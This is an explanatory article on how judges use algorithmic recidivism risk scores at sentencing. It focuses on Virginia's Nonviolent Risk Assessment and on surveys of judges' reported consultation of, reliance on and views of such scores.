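# How judges use algorithmic risk scores in sentencing: what they report and what the records show

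## How a risk score reaches a sentencing judge

A risk score at sentencing is a number or category that estimates how likely a convicted person is to commit further crimes. It is computed from facts about the person by a fixed rule. Criminologists call further crime recidivism, and each study has to choose a measure of it, such as a new felony conviction within three years of release. A growing number of American courts give judges a risk score before they choose between prison and a lighter sanction. The score is advisory in the states where they do so, so its effect depends on whether and how judges use it.

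Judges estimated risk long before they had scoring instruments. Hyatt and Chanenson (2016), in *The Use of Risk Assessment at Sentencing*, call the judge's own impression, based on experience, the "first generation" of risk assessment. Second-generation instruments add up fixed facts such as criminal history and age at first offense. Later generations include factors that can change, such as addiction or employment, and the newest ones tie the result to a plan for managing the individual. Because an instrument applies a fixed rule, two clerks who enter the same facts get the same score, and anyone with later conviction records can check how well it predicted. A judge's estimate can take in far more, including a defendant's manner in court or a letter from an employer, but the judge rarely explains how much each factor counted. One policy advocate told Hyatt and Chanenson that it is unclear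 whether most judges assess risk appropriately.

Some recent accounts call these scoring tools artificial intelligence. Most are plainer than that: points worksheets with weights that come from a regression on old cases. Researchers collect facts about past offenders, find out who reoffended, and fit an equation. In logistic regression, a common choice, the equation is

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

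where p is the probability of recidivism, each x is a fact about the person (1 for "on probation at the time", 0 for "not on probation") and each b is the weight that best fits the data. Rounding the weights to whole numbers gives a form that a person can total by hand. A factor belongs on the form if it comes before reoffending and correlates with it. It need not cause it, as *Assessing Risk* (2019), an article in the journal *Judicature*, points out.

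Some commercial vendors keep their formulas secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a man objected that he could not examine the basis of a proprietary score used in his sentencing, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal. Virginia publishes its worksheet, so secrecy cannot explain a Virginia judge's distrust of it.

### Virginia's Nonviolent Risk Assessment

In 1994 Virginia's legislature abolished parole and lengthened prison terms for violent offenders. To keep the prisons from overflowing, it wanted to send fewer nonviolent offenders there. It told a new judicial-branch agency, the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission, to study whether a statistical instrument could select the lowest-risk 25 percent of incarceration-bound drug and property offenders for sanctions other than prison. The Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) describes what followed. The Commission had an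 instrument by 1996, and pilot courts began using it in 1997. The National Center for State Courts, an outside research group, evaluated the pilots, and the Commission ran its own validation study in 2001. Courts across the state began using the form, called the Nonviolent Risk Assessment (NVRA), in July 2002.

According to Hyatt and Chanenson, the legislature directed the Commission in 2004 to widen the scope of its recommendation. After a new recidivism study between 2010 and 2012, the Commission found that separate instruments for drug offenders and for larceny and fraud offenders predicted better than a single form. The separate instruments took effect in July 2013.

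The NVRA remains in force. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission received 4,225 completed assessments for eligible offenders in fiscal year 2025, and the last change in its history of the instrument is the split into two forms. The Commission changed the wider sentencing guidelines for everyone sentenced from July 1, 2025, according to its *What's New* page. The fiscal year 2025 figures end on June 30, 2025, so they describe sentencing under the earlier guidelines.

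A case reaches the NVRA through those guidelines. A prosecutor or probation officer fills in worksheets on the current offense and the criminal record, and these produce a recommended sentence. If the recommendation is probation, the NVRA does not apply, since there is no incarceration to avoid. If it is jail or prison, the preparer checks three exclusions:

- distribution of an ounce or more of cocaine;
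- a current or earlier conviction for a violent felony;
- an offense for which the law requires a minimum term of incarceration.

More than 60 percent of the guidelines forms for fiscal year 2025 were for nonviolent offenses, but only 40 percent of the offenders in those cases were eligible for risk assessment.

The preparer adds up the points for each eligible defendant. *Assessing Risk* lists five factors on the larceny form: age at the time of the offense, gender, earlier adult felony convictions, earlier adult incarcerations, and whether the person was under legal restraint, such as probation, at the time. Hyatt and Chanenson report that the Commission built its model with logistic regression and survival analysis, which also uses the time until a person reoffends. If the total is below a cut-off, the form recommends an alternative sentence. Otherwise the guidelines' ordinary recommendation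 stands.

The Commission set the cut-off so that 25 percent of offenders would avoid prison if judges always followed the advice. "Low risk" therefore refers to a share of the caseload, not a level of danger that anyone had judged tolerable. In fiscal year 2025, 49 percent of assessed offenders received the low-risk recommendation, about twice the original target. The 2004 instruction probably explains part of the gap. The exclusions may also contribute, because they remove people with violent records before scoring begins.

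Dana, an invented defendant, is 44 and has pleaded guilty to felony larceny. She has one earlier felony conviction, for which she served time, and she was not on probation when she stole. The guidelines recommend a prison term of about 14 months. No exclusion applies, so the preparer scores her. The points in this example are also invented and are not Virginia's official weights. Suppose the form adds 10 points for being under 25, none for being over 40, 5 for being male, 4 for an earlier felony conviction, 5 for an earlier incarceration and 6 for being on probation, with a cut-off of 20. Dana's total is 0 + 0 + 4 + 5 + 0 = 9, which is below the cut-off, so the form recommends an alternative to prison.

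Dana's accomplice, a 23-year-old man with the same record, committed the same theft but scores 10 + 5 + 4 + 5 + 0 = 24, so he doesn't get the recommendation she does. The larceny form has no line for a new job, so if he has just found steady work, a judge who thinks it matters has to consider it separately. Someone with 19 points would get the same recommendation as Dana, who has 9.

The advice can only make a sentence lighter. A high NVRA score leaves the ordinary recommendation unchanged, whereas Virginia's separate instrument for sex offenders raises the top of the recommended range by 50, 100 or 300 percent. An "alternative" includes probation, drug treatment, or less than twelve months in a local jail in place of a prison term. In fiscal year 2025, about a third of the defendants who received a recommended alternative went to jail. If Dana spent eight months in the county jail, the judge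 would be recorded as having followed the recommendation.

The judge can also send Dana to prison for the full 14 months. Virginia's guidelines are voluntary, but judges must explain in writing any sentence outside the recommended range. When a defendant has a low-risk recommendation, the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission counts either an alternative sentence or a term within the ordinary range as agreement with the guidelines. A judge who disregards Dana's score and imposes 14 months therefore does not have to give a written reason. Dana also could not appeal on the ground that the judge disregarded her score, because the statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *Use of discretionary sentencing guidelines*, rules out appellate review of a failure to follow its provisions.

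Under this accounting rule, Virginia counted judges as agreeing with the guidelines in 88 percent of NVRA-eligible cases in fiscal year 2025, even though they gave an alternative to just under half of the defendants for whom the form recommended one. A judge can pass over the recommendation without giving a reason, so the sentencing records rarely explain why it happened, and researchers have had to ask judges.

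### How well the score sorts people

The Commission tested the revised forms in 2012 on large samples of eligible offenders. It defined recidivism as a new felony conviction within three years of release from incarceration. Among drug offenders, 12 percent of those classed as low risk were reconvicted, compared with 44 percent of those classed as higher risk. Among property offenders, the figures were 19 and 38 percent.

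The drug form separates people by risk much better than the property form. Higher-risk drug offenders were reconvicted at nearly four times the rate of lower-risk ones, compared with twice the rate for property offenders. Neither form comes close to identifying who will reoffend. Of every 100 property offenders rated higher-risk, 62 had no new felony conviction in the three years, and nearly one in five of those rated lower-risk had one.

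Two features of the test limit what a judge can conclude from it. The researchers followed people after incarceration, while the recommendation concerns people who might avoid prison and who could fare better or worse. The four percentages also aren't compared with judges' own predictions, so they show that the score is informative about groups of offenders, but not how much it adds to what an experienced judge already suspects from the criminal record.

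An older objection is that a group's rate should not determine what happens to one person. Hyatt and Chanenson describe scholars who consider forecasts from group data too imprecise to act on in a single case. Others reply that doctors and insurers act on such forecasts every day. Defenders also point out that a judge who predicts from experience is generalizing from earlier defendants too, but without a record of how those predictions turned out. This answers the objection to statistics but leaves open whether a prediction should affect punishment at all.

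### Why risk may count beside blame

A strict retributivist would say that the risk of reoffending should not affect the sentence, because punishment should match the blameworthiness of the crime, and we are assuming that Dana and her accomplice are equally to blame. A utilitarian would ask whether punishment prevents future crime, and would see little reason to pay to imprison someone unlikely to offend again. In 1974 the legal scholar Norval Morris proposed a combination of the two views, which he called limiting retributivism. What the offender deserves sets an upper limit on the sentence, and the judge may weigh practical concerns, including the risk of reoffending, within the range of punishments that are "not undeserved".

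The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that drafts model statutes, took this approach in its 2017 revision of the Model Penal Code. Section 6B.09(3), quoted in *Assessing Risk*, directs sentencing commissions to develop instruments that identify offenders who present "an unusually low risk to public safety". Where it is reasonably feasible to identify them, the court may impose a community sanction, or a shorter prison term than the statute or guidelines indicate. The NVRA fits the theory fairly well, since a score can spare someone prison but cannot raise a sentence above the ordinary recommendation. A retributivist can still object that Dana's accomplice goes to prison for a theft that earns her probation, and that the difference is due to his age and sex. A limiting retributivist can answer the charge that he suffers more than he deserves, but has a weaker answer to the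 charge of unequal treatment.

### Four things that "using" a score can mean

A judge who reports using risk scores may mean any of several things, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about another.

| Term | Meaning | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | The judge looks at the score before sentencing | Surveys, interviews, signed forms |
| Reliance | The judge gives the score weight when estimating risk | Surveys and interviews |
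| Following | The sentence matches the recommendation | Sentencing records |
| Influence | The sentence differs from what it would have been without the score | Experiments and comparisons between similar cases |

It is hard to establish from court records whether a judge even consulted the risk score. Virginia law requires judges to announce in court that they have reviewed the guidelines forms, and to sign them. According to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Guidelines Data* page, the NVRA is among the drug and property worksheets. A signature therefore shows that the score was in the packet, but is little evidence that the judge read it.

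A single case can also involve some of the four without the others. One judge might give Dana probation because she is 44 and stole little, without ever looking at her score, and the records would count this as following the recommendation. Another might trust the score completely and still send her to prison because the county has no treatment program. A third might shorten her term from 16 months to 12 because of the low score, with both terms inside the guidelines' range. The score would then have influenced the sentence, but the records would show that the judge did not follow the recommendation.

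A score can affect a case even when the judge has not consulted it. Hyatt and Chanenson note that prosecutors and defense lawyers may see the results during plea bargaining. In Virginia, 90 percent of guidelines cases in fiscal year 2025 ended in guilty pleas, so a low score could shape some agreements before they reach the judge.

Influence is the hardest of the four to measure because it depends on what sentence the judge would have imposed without the score. If 45 of 100 defendants with low-risk recommendations receive an alternative, the follow rate is 45 percent. If 40 of those 45 would have received an alternative anyway, the score changed the outcome for 5 people. If only 10 would have, it changed the outcome for 35. The sentencing records would be the same either way. To tell the difference, researchers need judges who decide the same case without a score, or comparable defendants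 who were sentenced before the score existed.

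## The survey of Virginia's felony judges

To learn what the sentencing records leave out, Monahan, Metz and Garrett (2018) surveyed the judges of Virginia's Circuit Courts, which handle every felony case in the state. For *Judicial Appraisals of Risk Assessment in Sentencing*, they mailed a brief questionnaire to all 161 judges between November 2017 and January 2018, about fifteen years after the NVRA went statewide. Eighty-five replied, a response rate of 52.8 percent.

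The researchers knew of no statewide survey of judges with a higher response rate, although the U.S. Sentencing Commission has had about the same rate with federal judges. Donald Lemons, the chief justice of the Virginia Supreme Court, supplied a cover letter encouraging judges to take part. The letter probably increased the number of replies. It may also have given judges the impression that the court system took the instrument seriously, and some may therefore have overstated how regularly they used it.

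The judges answered anonymously. Judges willing to be interviewed could mail back a separate postcard, which kept their names apart from their answers. This was a sensible precaution because Virginia's legislature elects judges for eight-year terms and interviews them before reappointment. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, report that compliance with the sentencing guidelines became a formal part of that review in 2009, so a judge might well hesitate to admit by name to ignoring part of the guidelines packet. But because the survey was anonymous, nobody can match a judge's answers to the sentences that judge imposed.

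### Eight questions

All eight questions concerned the sentencing of drug and property offenders, the group for which Virginia designed the NVRA. The table gives the questions in shortened form, and figures marked "about" are rounded.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Should the sentence depend only on the seriousness of the crime, or also on the risk of another crime? | About 80 percent: also on risk |
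| How familiar are you with the NVRA? | About 80 percent: familiar or very familiar |
| How often do you consider its results before sentencing? | Always or almost always 46.4 percent; usually 28.6; sometimes 9.5; rarely 9.5; never 6.0 |
| In judging the risk of another crime, do you rely on the NVRA or on judicial experience? | Mainly the NVRA 4.8 percent; both equally 53.6; mainly experience 38.1 |
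| How adequate are the alternatives to imprisonment in your area? | Less than adequate 70 percent; virtually non-existent 5 |
| Would more alternatives change your sentencing? | About 75 percent: yes |
| If judges had to give a written reason for refusing an alternative to a low-risk offender, would they impose more alternatives? | Yes 60 percent; no 40 |
| Do you favor such a rule? | About a third in favor; 65 percent opposed |

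The questionnaire had no direct question about whether the score is helpful or accurate, although *Assessing Risk*, a summary of the research written for judges, opens by asking whether they find such information "helpful or irrelevant". The question about reliance is the closest substitute. A few judges also gave an opinion in the comments.

The opening question is about principle and does not mention the instrument. About four in five judges agreed that a sentence should reflect risk as well as the seriousness of the crime and the offender's blameworthiness, a view close to Norval Morris's hybrid theory. The remaining fifth took roughly the strict retributivist position, at least for these offenses. It was easy to agree that risk should count, because a judge could do so while giving it very little weight.

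About 67 of the judges thought that risk should count in sentencing, but only 39 always or almost always looked at the NVRA, so more than two dozen believed in weighing risk without consistently consulting the state's own measure of it. They presumably judged the defendant's risk in some other way. The abstract of *Judicial Appraisals of Risk Assessment in Sentencing* leads with the broad agreement on principle and does not mention how often judges consult the NVRA or whether they rely on it, so a reader who stops there could easily overestimate how much they use it.

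### How often judges say they look at the score

Eighty-four judges answered the question about considering the NVRA. Based on the reported percentages, 39 said they always or almost always consider it, 24 usually, 8 sometimes, 8 rarely and 5 never. If "usually" means in at least about half of cases, 63 of the 84 judges (75%) said they consider the score that often.

Later writers have described these answers in different tones. According to *Assessing Risk*, a strong majority of judges "usually" consider the results, while Stevenson and Doleac write that "only half" always or almost always do. Both descriptions are fair, because the share is 75 percent if judges who answered "usually" are counted and 46 percent if they are not. Anyone quoting the survey should say whether the figure includes them.

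"Considering" a score can also take very little effort. According to Stevenson and Doleac, the cover page of the paperwork a Virginia judge receives prominently shows the sentence range that the guidelines recommend. Just below it is a checkbox labeled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which the preparer ticks if the defendant scored below the cut-off. To see the score itself, the judge has to turn to the worksheets behind the cover page, which give a points total but no estimate of how often people with that total reoffend.

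In Dana's case, one judge could just glance at the ticked box, while another could turn to the worksheet and see how her 9 points were made up. Both could truthfully say that they had considered the results, but only the second would know how far below the cut-off she was. The survey counts these judges together. Just glancing at the box is probably common among busy judges, although no question tested this.

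Some of the judges who reported using the NVRA less often may have received fewer completed forms. *Assessing Risk* reports that in fiscal year 2016 researchers could find completed NVRA information for 88 percent of eligible offenders. The rest may have had no form, or a form that never reached the Sentencing Commission. A judge in a courthouse where preparers often skipped the form might answer "sometimes" even after reading every form that arrived.

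Plea agreements are another possible reason. Stevenson and Doleac had no good data on how many agreements fix a specific sentence, but people in the system told them such agreements were common. A judge who rejects one must withdraw from the case and pass it to a colleague. When the two sides have already agreed on a sentence, the judge has less reason to study the defendant's risk. A judge with many such cases could answer "rarely" without objecting to the instrument.

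These explanations fit poorly for the five judges who answered "never", because nearly any judge would have some occasion to look at the instrument. Unfamiliarity is a likelier explanation for some of them. About one judge in five did not claim to be familiar with the NVRA, which the researchers found unsurprising because Virginia judges had received almost no training in risk assessment.

### What judges rely on when they estimate risk

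Of the 84 judges, only 4 said they relied mainly on the NVRA to decide how likely an offender was to commit another crime. Another 45 said they relied on it and on their own experience equally, and 32 said they relied mainly on experience, which together account for 81 of the 84. These self-reports give little support to the fear that judges will hand over their judgment to a formula. They also don't support the claim that judges dismiss the formula, since 49 of the 84 relied on it at least as much as on their experience.

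Stevenson and Doleac describe the 38 percent as judges who rely primarily on experience "when making decisions", but the survey question concerned only the estimate of risk. A judge can rely on the score for that estimate and still decide the sentence on other grounds.

Some judges consult the NVRA in most cases but trust their own estimate more. Stevenson and Doleac also contrast the 38 percent who rely mainly on experience with the half who always or almost always consult the NVRA, as if these were separate groups, but the groups overlap once judges who "usually" consult it are included. If the same 84 judges answered both questions, the 63 who consult the score at least usually and the 32 who rely mainly on experience add up to 95, so at least 11 judges must belong to both groups. (If a different judge skipped each question, the minimum is 10.)

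That may be a reasonable way to work. A judge can check whether the score contradicts a first impression and move on if it doesn't. On the questionnaire, such a judge might choose "mainly experience", because experience decides most cases, or "equally", because the judge considers both in every case. The researchers did not define equal reliance, and a simple definition would have been hard to give, since judges don't assign a percentage to a hunch and average it with the score.

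The two sources also draw on much of the same information. An experienced judge reading the file will notice most of the factors the larceny form counts and will often reach the same conclusion. If the judge and the form both rate Dana as low risk, it makes no difference how much the judge relies on each.

A case where the judge and the score disagree would reveal more. Suppose the judge learns that Dana has an untreated addiction and expects her to steal again, but her score is still 9. A judge who relies equally on the score and their own judgment might move partway toward the score, or might decide that the form missed something important and disregard it. The survey has no question about what judges do when they disagree with the score, although that is when it is most likely to change their minds.

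Of the judges who answered, 58 percent said they relied on the NVRA score at least as much as on their own experience when estimating risk. This is suggestive evidence, at most, that judges find the score helpful. A judge who relies mainly on experience may still find the score useful in close cases, and one who relies on both equally may do so because the state put the score in the guidelines, without any view on how well it predicts. The reliance figures are even weaker evidence about the score's accuracy, since judges seldom learn what became of the people they sentenced and the cover page does not include the Commission's reconviction rates.

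### What the judges added in their own words

The questionnaire left room for comments, and the published ones vary widely. One judge described the NVRA as "a useful tool within the general sentencing scheme". Another supported it because Virginia uses the score only to reduce recommendations of incarceration, not to increase them. That approval depends on how Virginia applies the instrument, so it can't be counted as support for risk scores in states where a high result can count against the defendant.

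A more guarded judge wanted judges and litigants to be told clearly that the NVRA "aids but does not supplant judicial judgment". This was already true in law, since the guidelines are voluntary. The comment suggests that the judge worried about how others might treat the recommendation. It is also consistent with the responses of the majority, who gave the score and their own experience equal weight.

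One judge, at the skeptical extreme, admitted to paying "very little attention" to the worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics." The remark has become the best-known line from the Virginia research, and both *Assessing Risk* and Stevenson and Doleac repeat it. It is unfair as a criticism of the instrument, because the Sentencing Commission had checked the forecasts against later convictions. The judge may instead have meant that no one should punish a person based on a prediction, but the remark is too short to tell.

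It is also the view of one judge. *Assessing Risk* reports that 12 percent of judges were uncomfortable with risk assessment or preferred judicial judgment, but it doesn't explain how the researchers counted them. The figure cannot come from the reliance question, on which 38.1 percent preferred experience. It may cover judges who volunteered an objection, in which case it reveals little about those who left the space blank. Comments like these are good evidence that some of Virginia's judges hold a view, but not of how many do.

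Several judges who liked the instrument complained about access to treatment. "The problem is the lack of useful alternatives," one wrote, explaining that several counties in the circuit had no inpatient treatment. Another reported a thirteen-week wait for a first interview with the local mental health service, with no way of knowing how much longer treatment would take to start. This judge wanted a statute guaranteeing equal access to drug treatment throughout the state.

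### Missing alternatives and unwritten reasons

These complaints match the answers to the fixed questions. Three quarters of the judges considered the local alternatives less than adequate or virtually non-existent, and about three quarters said that more alternatives would change how they sentence. These judges may accept that a defendant is low risk and still see nowhere suitable to send her. Treatment capacity varies between circuits, and sentences vary with it, so the complaint has some support beyond what the judges report.

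But the shortage cannot explain every recommendation that judges don't follow. The researchers gave outpatient drug and mental health programs as examples of alternatives, but a short jail term also counts, and Dana's judge could impose one, or ordinary probation, without a treatment center. A judge who calls the alternatives inadequate may mean that the lighter sanctions available would do nothing about the addiction behind the theft. That answer would reflect the judge's view of what the sentence is for as much as the state of local services.

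Another weakness of the question about changing one's practice is that it asks judges to predict their behavior under conditions they have not experienced. Judges can easily say yes, because the answer commits them to nothing and attributes the present pattern of sentences to a lack of money. The answer also does not show how many sentences would change, or for which defendants.

The last two questions were about a rule Virginia did not have, which would make the low-risk recommendation presumptive. Judges would be expected to give a low-risk offender an alternative sentence or write down a reason for not doing so. Sixty percent of the judges thought the rule would lead to more alternative sentences, and 65 percent opposed it.

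The two majorities, 60 and 65 percent, add up to 125 percent, so at least 25 percent of the judges believed that the rule would produce more alternative sentences but opposed it anyway. Some may have thought that the extra alternatives would go to the wrong people. Others may have resented being told to justify a decision that the law left to them.

The published comments are mostly about time. One judge said that written explanations for departing from the guidelines were already a burden. A second said that paperwork takes time away from hearing and deciding cases when staffing stays the same. A third estimated that it took 3 to 10 minutes per sentencing and called it "an unnecessary drag on our criminal dockets".

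Based on the figures in *Assessing Risk*, judges declined to follow just under 2,000 low-risk recommendations in fiscal year 2016. Written reasons would have taken about 100 hours across the state at 3 minutes each, or about 330 hours at 10 minutes each. Divided among 161 judges, that is between 40 minutes and two hours per judge for the year. Judges with heavy drug dockets would have spent longer, and the total would fall if the rule led judges to decline fewer recommendations. Even so, this seems too little time to explain why two in three judges opposed the rule. Discomfort with having to defend their decisions is probably a larger reason.

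The 60 percent who expected more alternative sentences must have thought that some judges, perhaps including themselves, would choose an alternative rather than explain a refusal. A rule that only requires a reason would change nothing if every judge already had a good one and was willing to write it down. Judges might avoid explaining a refusal because their reasons were weak, or because an alternative would be quicker on a crowded day. Whether the extra alternatives would be well chosen depends heavily on which explanation is right, and the survey results don't show which it is.

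### Why the answers go together

Monahan and colleagues also tested whether judges' answers to one question were related to their answers to another. They used gamma, a measure of association for answers that have an order, such as "never" to "always", but no exact distance between them. To calculate it, a researcher compares every possible pair of judges. Suppose that Judge A always consults the NVRA and relies on it equally with experience, while Judge B rarely consults it and relies mainly on experience. A is higher than B on both questions, so the pair agrees in direction. If B rarely consulted the score but relied mainly on it when estimating risk, the pair would disagree. With C as the number of pairs that agree and D as the number that disagree,

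gamma = (C − D) / (C + D)

Gamma compares pairs of judges who differed on both of two questions. It is 1 if the judge who ranked higher on one question also ranked higher on the other in every pair, and 0 if this was true in half the pairs. Gamma was .74 between consulting the NVRA score and relying on it, which means that the judge who consulted the score more often also relied on it more in about 87 percent of pairs. It was .51 between familiarity with the NVRA and consulting the score, which means that the more familiar judge also consulted it more often in about 75 percent of pairs.

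Both associations are substantial, but gamma overstates them a little because it ignores ties. More than half of the judges said they used both sources equally. The 81 judges who chose one of the three main answers on reliance form 3,240 pairs, and in 1,492 of these both judges gave the same answer. The calculation leaves out those pairs, along with any in which the judges consult the score equally often, so at most 54 percent of the pairs contribute to the .74. Measures that account for ties would give a lower figure.

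A strong association between consulting the score and relying on it does not show which leads to the other. Judges who look at the score regularly may come to trust it as they see it pick out defendants who seem safe to release, or judges who distrust it may stop looking at it. Both habits could also follow from a belief that risk should count in sentencing, since a judge who thinks only blame should count has little use for a forecast. Because each judge answered all the questions at one sitting, some will have adjusted one answer to fit another, for example to avoid reporting reliance on a form they had just said they never read.

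The same problem affects the link between familiarity and consulting, which matters more in practice. If familiarity leads judges to consult the score, training them should increase its use. But judges also become familiar with a form by using it, so a training course might teach the others what the NVRA is without making them want to consult it. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations, but a court system could test them by training some judges, chosen at random, before the rest and comparing how often each group consulted the score afterward.

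### The judges who did not answer

The survey went to all 161 Circuit Court judges, so its uncertainty comes from nonresponse rather than random sampling. Seventy-six judges did not reply, and one of the 85 who did left the question about consulting blank, so 77 of the 161 answers to that question are missing. If the judges who answered differ from those who did not, a problem called nonresponse bias, the percentages describe only those who answered.

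Sixty-three judges said that they consult the score at least usually, but 77 of the 161 judges did not answer the survey. If none of those 77 consult it that often, the share among all judges is 39 percent (63 of 161). If all of them do, it is 87 percent (140 of 161). The true share lies between these limits, provided that the judges who answered described their own practice correctly. The same calculation works for the other answers.

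| What the judge reports | Among those who answered | Lowest possible among all 161 | Highest possible among all 161 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consults the score at least usually | 75 percent | 39 percent | 87 percent |
| Consults it always or almost always | 46 percent | 24 percent | 72 percent |
| Relies on it at least as much as on experience | 58 percent | 30 percent | 78 percent |
| Relies mainly on experience | 38 percent | 20 percent | 68 percent |

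These ranges are far wider than an ordinary margin of error. If the 84 judges had been a random sample of the 161, the usual formula would put the share who at least usually consult the score between about 69 and 81 percent. That formula doesn't account for judges choosing whether to respond. Without some assumption about the judges who didn't respond, no result in this survey could prove much about the majority of Virginia's judges, because even a unanimous answer from all 85 respondents would represent only 53 percent of the bench.

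The extremes are unlikely, though. The claim that most Virginia judges usually consult the score would be false only if 17 or fewer of the 77 nonrespondents usually consulted it. That would be at most 22 percent of them, compared with 75 percent of the judges who answered. A gap that large is possible but would be surprising among people who hold the same office and receive the same forms. If the share among nonrespondents were half that among respondents, the overall share would still be about 57 percent.

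The claims about reliance are less secure. The share of judges who give the score at least equal standing would fall below half if 31 or fewer of the 77 missing judges did so, which is 40 percent, compared with 58 percent of those who answered. A difference that large could easily arise if judges with little interest in the NVRA were more likely to throw the questionnaire away. Strong critics may have been unusually keen to reply, as the remark about psychics suggests, which would make the published figures too low. But indifferent judges seem more likely to be missing, because they had little to complain about or report, so the true figures for consulting and reliance are probably somewhat lower than the published ones.

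## Other surveys of judges and court professionals

Virginia had used the NVRA statewide for about fifteen years when its judges answered the questionnaire. Few judges elsewhere have had that much experience with one instrument, so researchers often have to ask them about risk assessment in general. Their answers are harder to interpret because two judges who give the same answer may have different tools in mind, or none.

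### A national survey about no particular tool

For their 2016 report, Hyatt and Chanenson collected answers from 137 judges in 37 states. About 59 percent sat on state courts and the rest on county courts. The researchers call the sample small and non-representative. They report no response rate, so readers can't calculate the lowest and highest possible share of all judges who would give a particular answer, as they can with the Virginia figures.

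Of the 136 judges who answered a question about local practice, 57 percent believed that their jurisdiction systematically used at least one risk assessment tool at sentencing. For most of the others, the remaining questions were presumably hypothetical. Judges whose courts did use a tool also received different amounts of detail about the results. One Iowa judge complained that courts often learn only whether an offender is at low, medium or high risk, which is not enough to set suitable conditions. Virginia judges can see on the worksheet where the points came from.

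The judges agreed most on the broadest question. Of the 90 who answered it, 89 percent thought that risk assessment should be part of sentencing in some manner. A judge could agree with that and still not want the score to affect the choice between prison and probation. Arizona, for example, tells its judges that its instrument is validated only for setting the conditions of a sentence served in the community, so a judge there could support that use without supporting Virginia's.

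Support was weaker when Hyatt and Chanenson asked about specific purposes. About 28 percent of respondents strongly agreed that risk assessment was well suited to identifying low-risk people, and 21 percent strongly agreed that it was well suited to identifying high-risk people. The difference is small for a sample of this size, but it is consistent with the view of the Virginia judge who liked the NVRA because it could only reduce a sentence.

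### Whose opinion of accuracy?

The result that bears most directly on helpfulness comes from Hyatt and Chanenson, who asked judges what their colleagues generally thought about the accuracy of risk assessment. They report that 37.2 percent said their colleagues considered human judgment more accurate, fewer than 10 percent said their colleagues thought the tools were more accurate, and 13.9 percent said their colleagues considered the two equivalent. These shares add up to only about 60 percent, and the report does not account for the rest.

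The percentages appear to be based on all 137 participants, including those who did not answer the question. No whole number of judges out of the 83 who answered gives 37.2 or 13.9 percent, but 51 and 19 out of 137 do. That would leave 13 of the 83 for the tools, which is 9.5 percent of 137 and matches "less than ten percent". The missing 40 percent would then be the 54 judges who skipped the question.

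Another item in the report supports this explanation. Hyatt and Chanenson report that 67.0 percent of judges expected a positive effect on public safety, 5.5 percent a negative effect and 18.2 percent no effect. The first two figures match 61 and 5 of the 91 judges who answered, but the third matches 25 of the 137 who took part. Since 61, 5 and 25 add up to 91, the report apparently mixes percentages of those who answered with percentages of everyone who took part.

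If so, the published figures understate how uneven the accuracy answers were. Among the 83 judges who answered, about 61 percent said their colleagues trusted human judgment more, 16 percent said they trusted the tools more, and 23 percent said they considered the two equal.

Even the corrected figures describe what judges believe about other judges, though legal scholars have since cited the result as judges' view of their own accuracy. A judge usually sentences alone and may know a colleague's opinion of risk scores only from a casual complaint. One outspoken skeptic could influence the answers of everyone else in the courthouse. But people also sometimes attribute to their colleagues an opinion they would rather not admit to holding. The answers could therefore exaggerate judges' distrust of the tools or reflect it more accurately than answers to a direct question would.

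The belief conflicts with most of the research. Hyatt and Chanenson point to a large literature in which statistical methods generally predict better than unaided judgment. That literature does not show that every local tool predicts better than every local judge, especially when a court borrows a tool that nobody has tested on its own defendants.

### What judges expected the scores to do

Judges were split on how risk information would affect sentence length. Of the 92 who answered, 39.1 percent expected no meaningful effect, 38.1 percent expected shorter sentences on average, and 22.8 percent expected longer ones. Virginia's NVRA can only make a sentence lighter, but judges elsewhere who expected longer sentences may have imagined a tool that flags dangerous people. A Maine judge praised risk assessment for its potential to produce longer sentences for high-risk offenders and shorter ones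 for low-risk offenders.

Sixty-one judges, two thirds of the 91 who answered, expected the prison population to fall. The report gives the share as 44.5 percent, another figure that fits only the larger base. Since only 35 judges predicted shorter sentences, at least 26 expected fewer prisoners without predicting shorter sentences. They may have thought that courts would send some people to probation and leave other terms unchanged, which is roughly what Virginia's legislature intended.

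These were forecasts, and many came from judges who had never worked with a systematic tool. They show what judges hoped for or feared, but not how scores affect sentences.

The comments include some practical worries that do not appear in the Virginia comments. An Indiana judge admitted to not always understanding how the tools measure risk. A Louisiana judge mentioned the time it takes to review an assessment and the lack of any way to verify its data. A Pennsylvania judge thought the worst part would be explaining the assessment to a victim, and a Montana judge expected the public to see "softness" if people it wanted punished harshly avoided incarceration. A more accurate instrument would do little about the last two problems, since both arise when a judge has to defend a lenient sentence to someone else.

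### Juvenile courts in four states

For *Attitudes toward the Value and Usefulness of Structured Decision Making*, Shook and Sarri (2006) surveyed 665 professionals in twelve juvenile courts across four states. Their questions covered three kinds of instrument together, which they called structured decision making: risk assessments, needs assessments (which identify the services a young person requires), and classifications of how secure a placement should be.

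About 64 percent of the judges and probation officers used at least one such instrument, most often a risk assessment. Of those users, 69 percent used them in more than half of their cases. Multiplying the two figures suggests that roughly 44 percent of the judges and probation officers used an instrument that regularly, a smaller share than among the Virginia judges who answered their survey. The comparison is rough because Virginia judges receive the recommendation in their guidelines packet whether or not they want it.

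Unlike Monahan and colleagues in Virginia, Shook and Sarri asked respondents directly how valuable the instruments were. Respondents found them only somewhat valuable in making decisions. They rated needs assessment the most valuable kind and risk assessment the least, even though they used risk assessment most. Frequent use is not necessarily a sign of approval, because a court may require staff to complete a form that they consider a poor guide.

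The ranking makes sense for a juvenile court. If a needs assessment shows that a boy has a drug problem and has stopped attending school, a probation officer knows what to arrange. From a risk score, the officer might learn only that he is likely to be arrested again. Virginia judges who complained about missing treatment programs seem to have been similarly frustrated, since the NVRA can recommend an alternative without identifying what the defendant needs or whether the county offers it.

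Judges were less likely than probation officers to use the instruments but more likely to find them valuable. Professionals who used them more often also valued them more, though it is unclear which came first. Many respondents agreed with the instruments' goals, such as sending fewer young people to secure facilities, but felt that the instruments had not achieved them.

Legal scholars later cited a four-state survey of juvenile courts, almost certainly this one, as finding that half of judges and probation officers frequently override the recommendations. They added that judges were especially likely to do so where community and residential placements were scarce. The figure is not in the 2006 conference abstract and probably comes from the later journal article, Shook and Sarri's *Structured decision making in juvenile justice* (2007). The abstract does list a lack of suitable options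 and conflict with the professional's own judgment as obstacles to following a recommendation.

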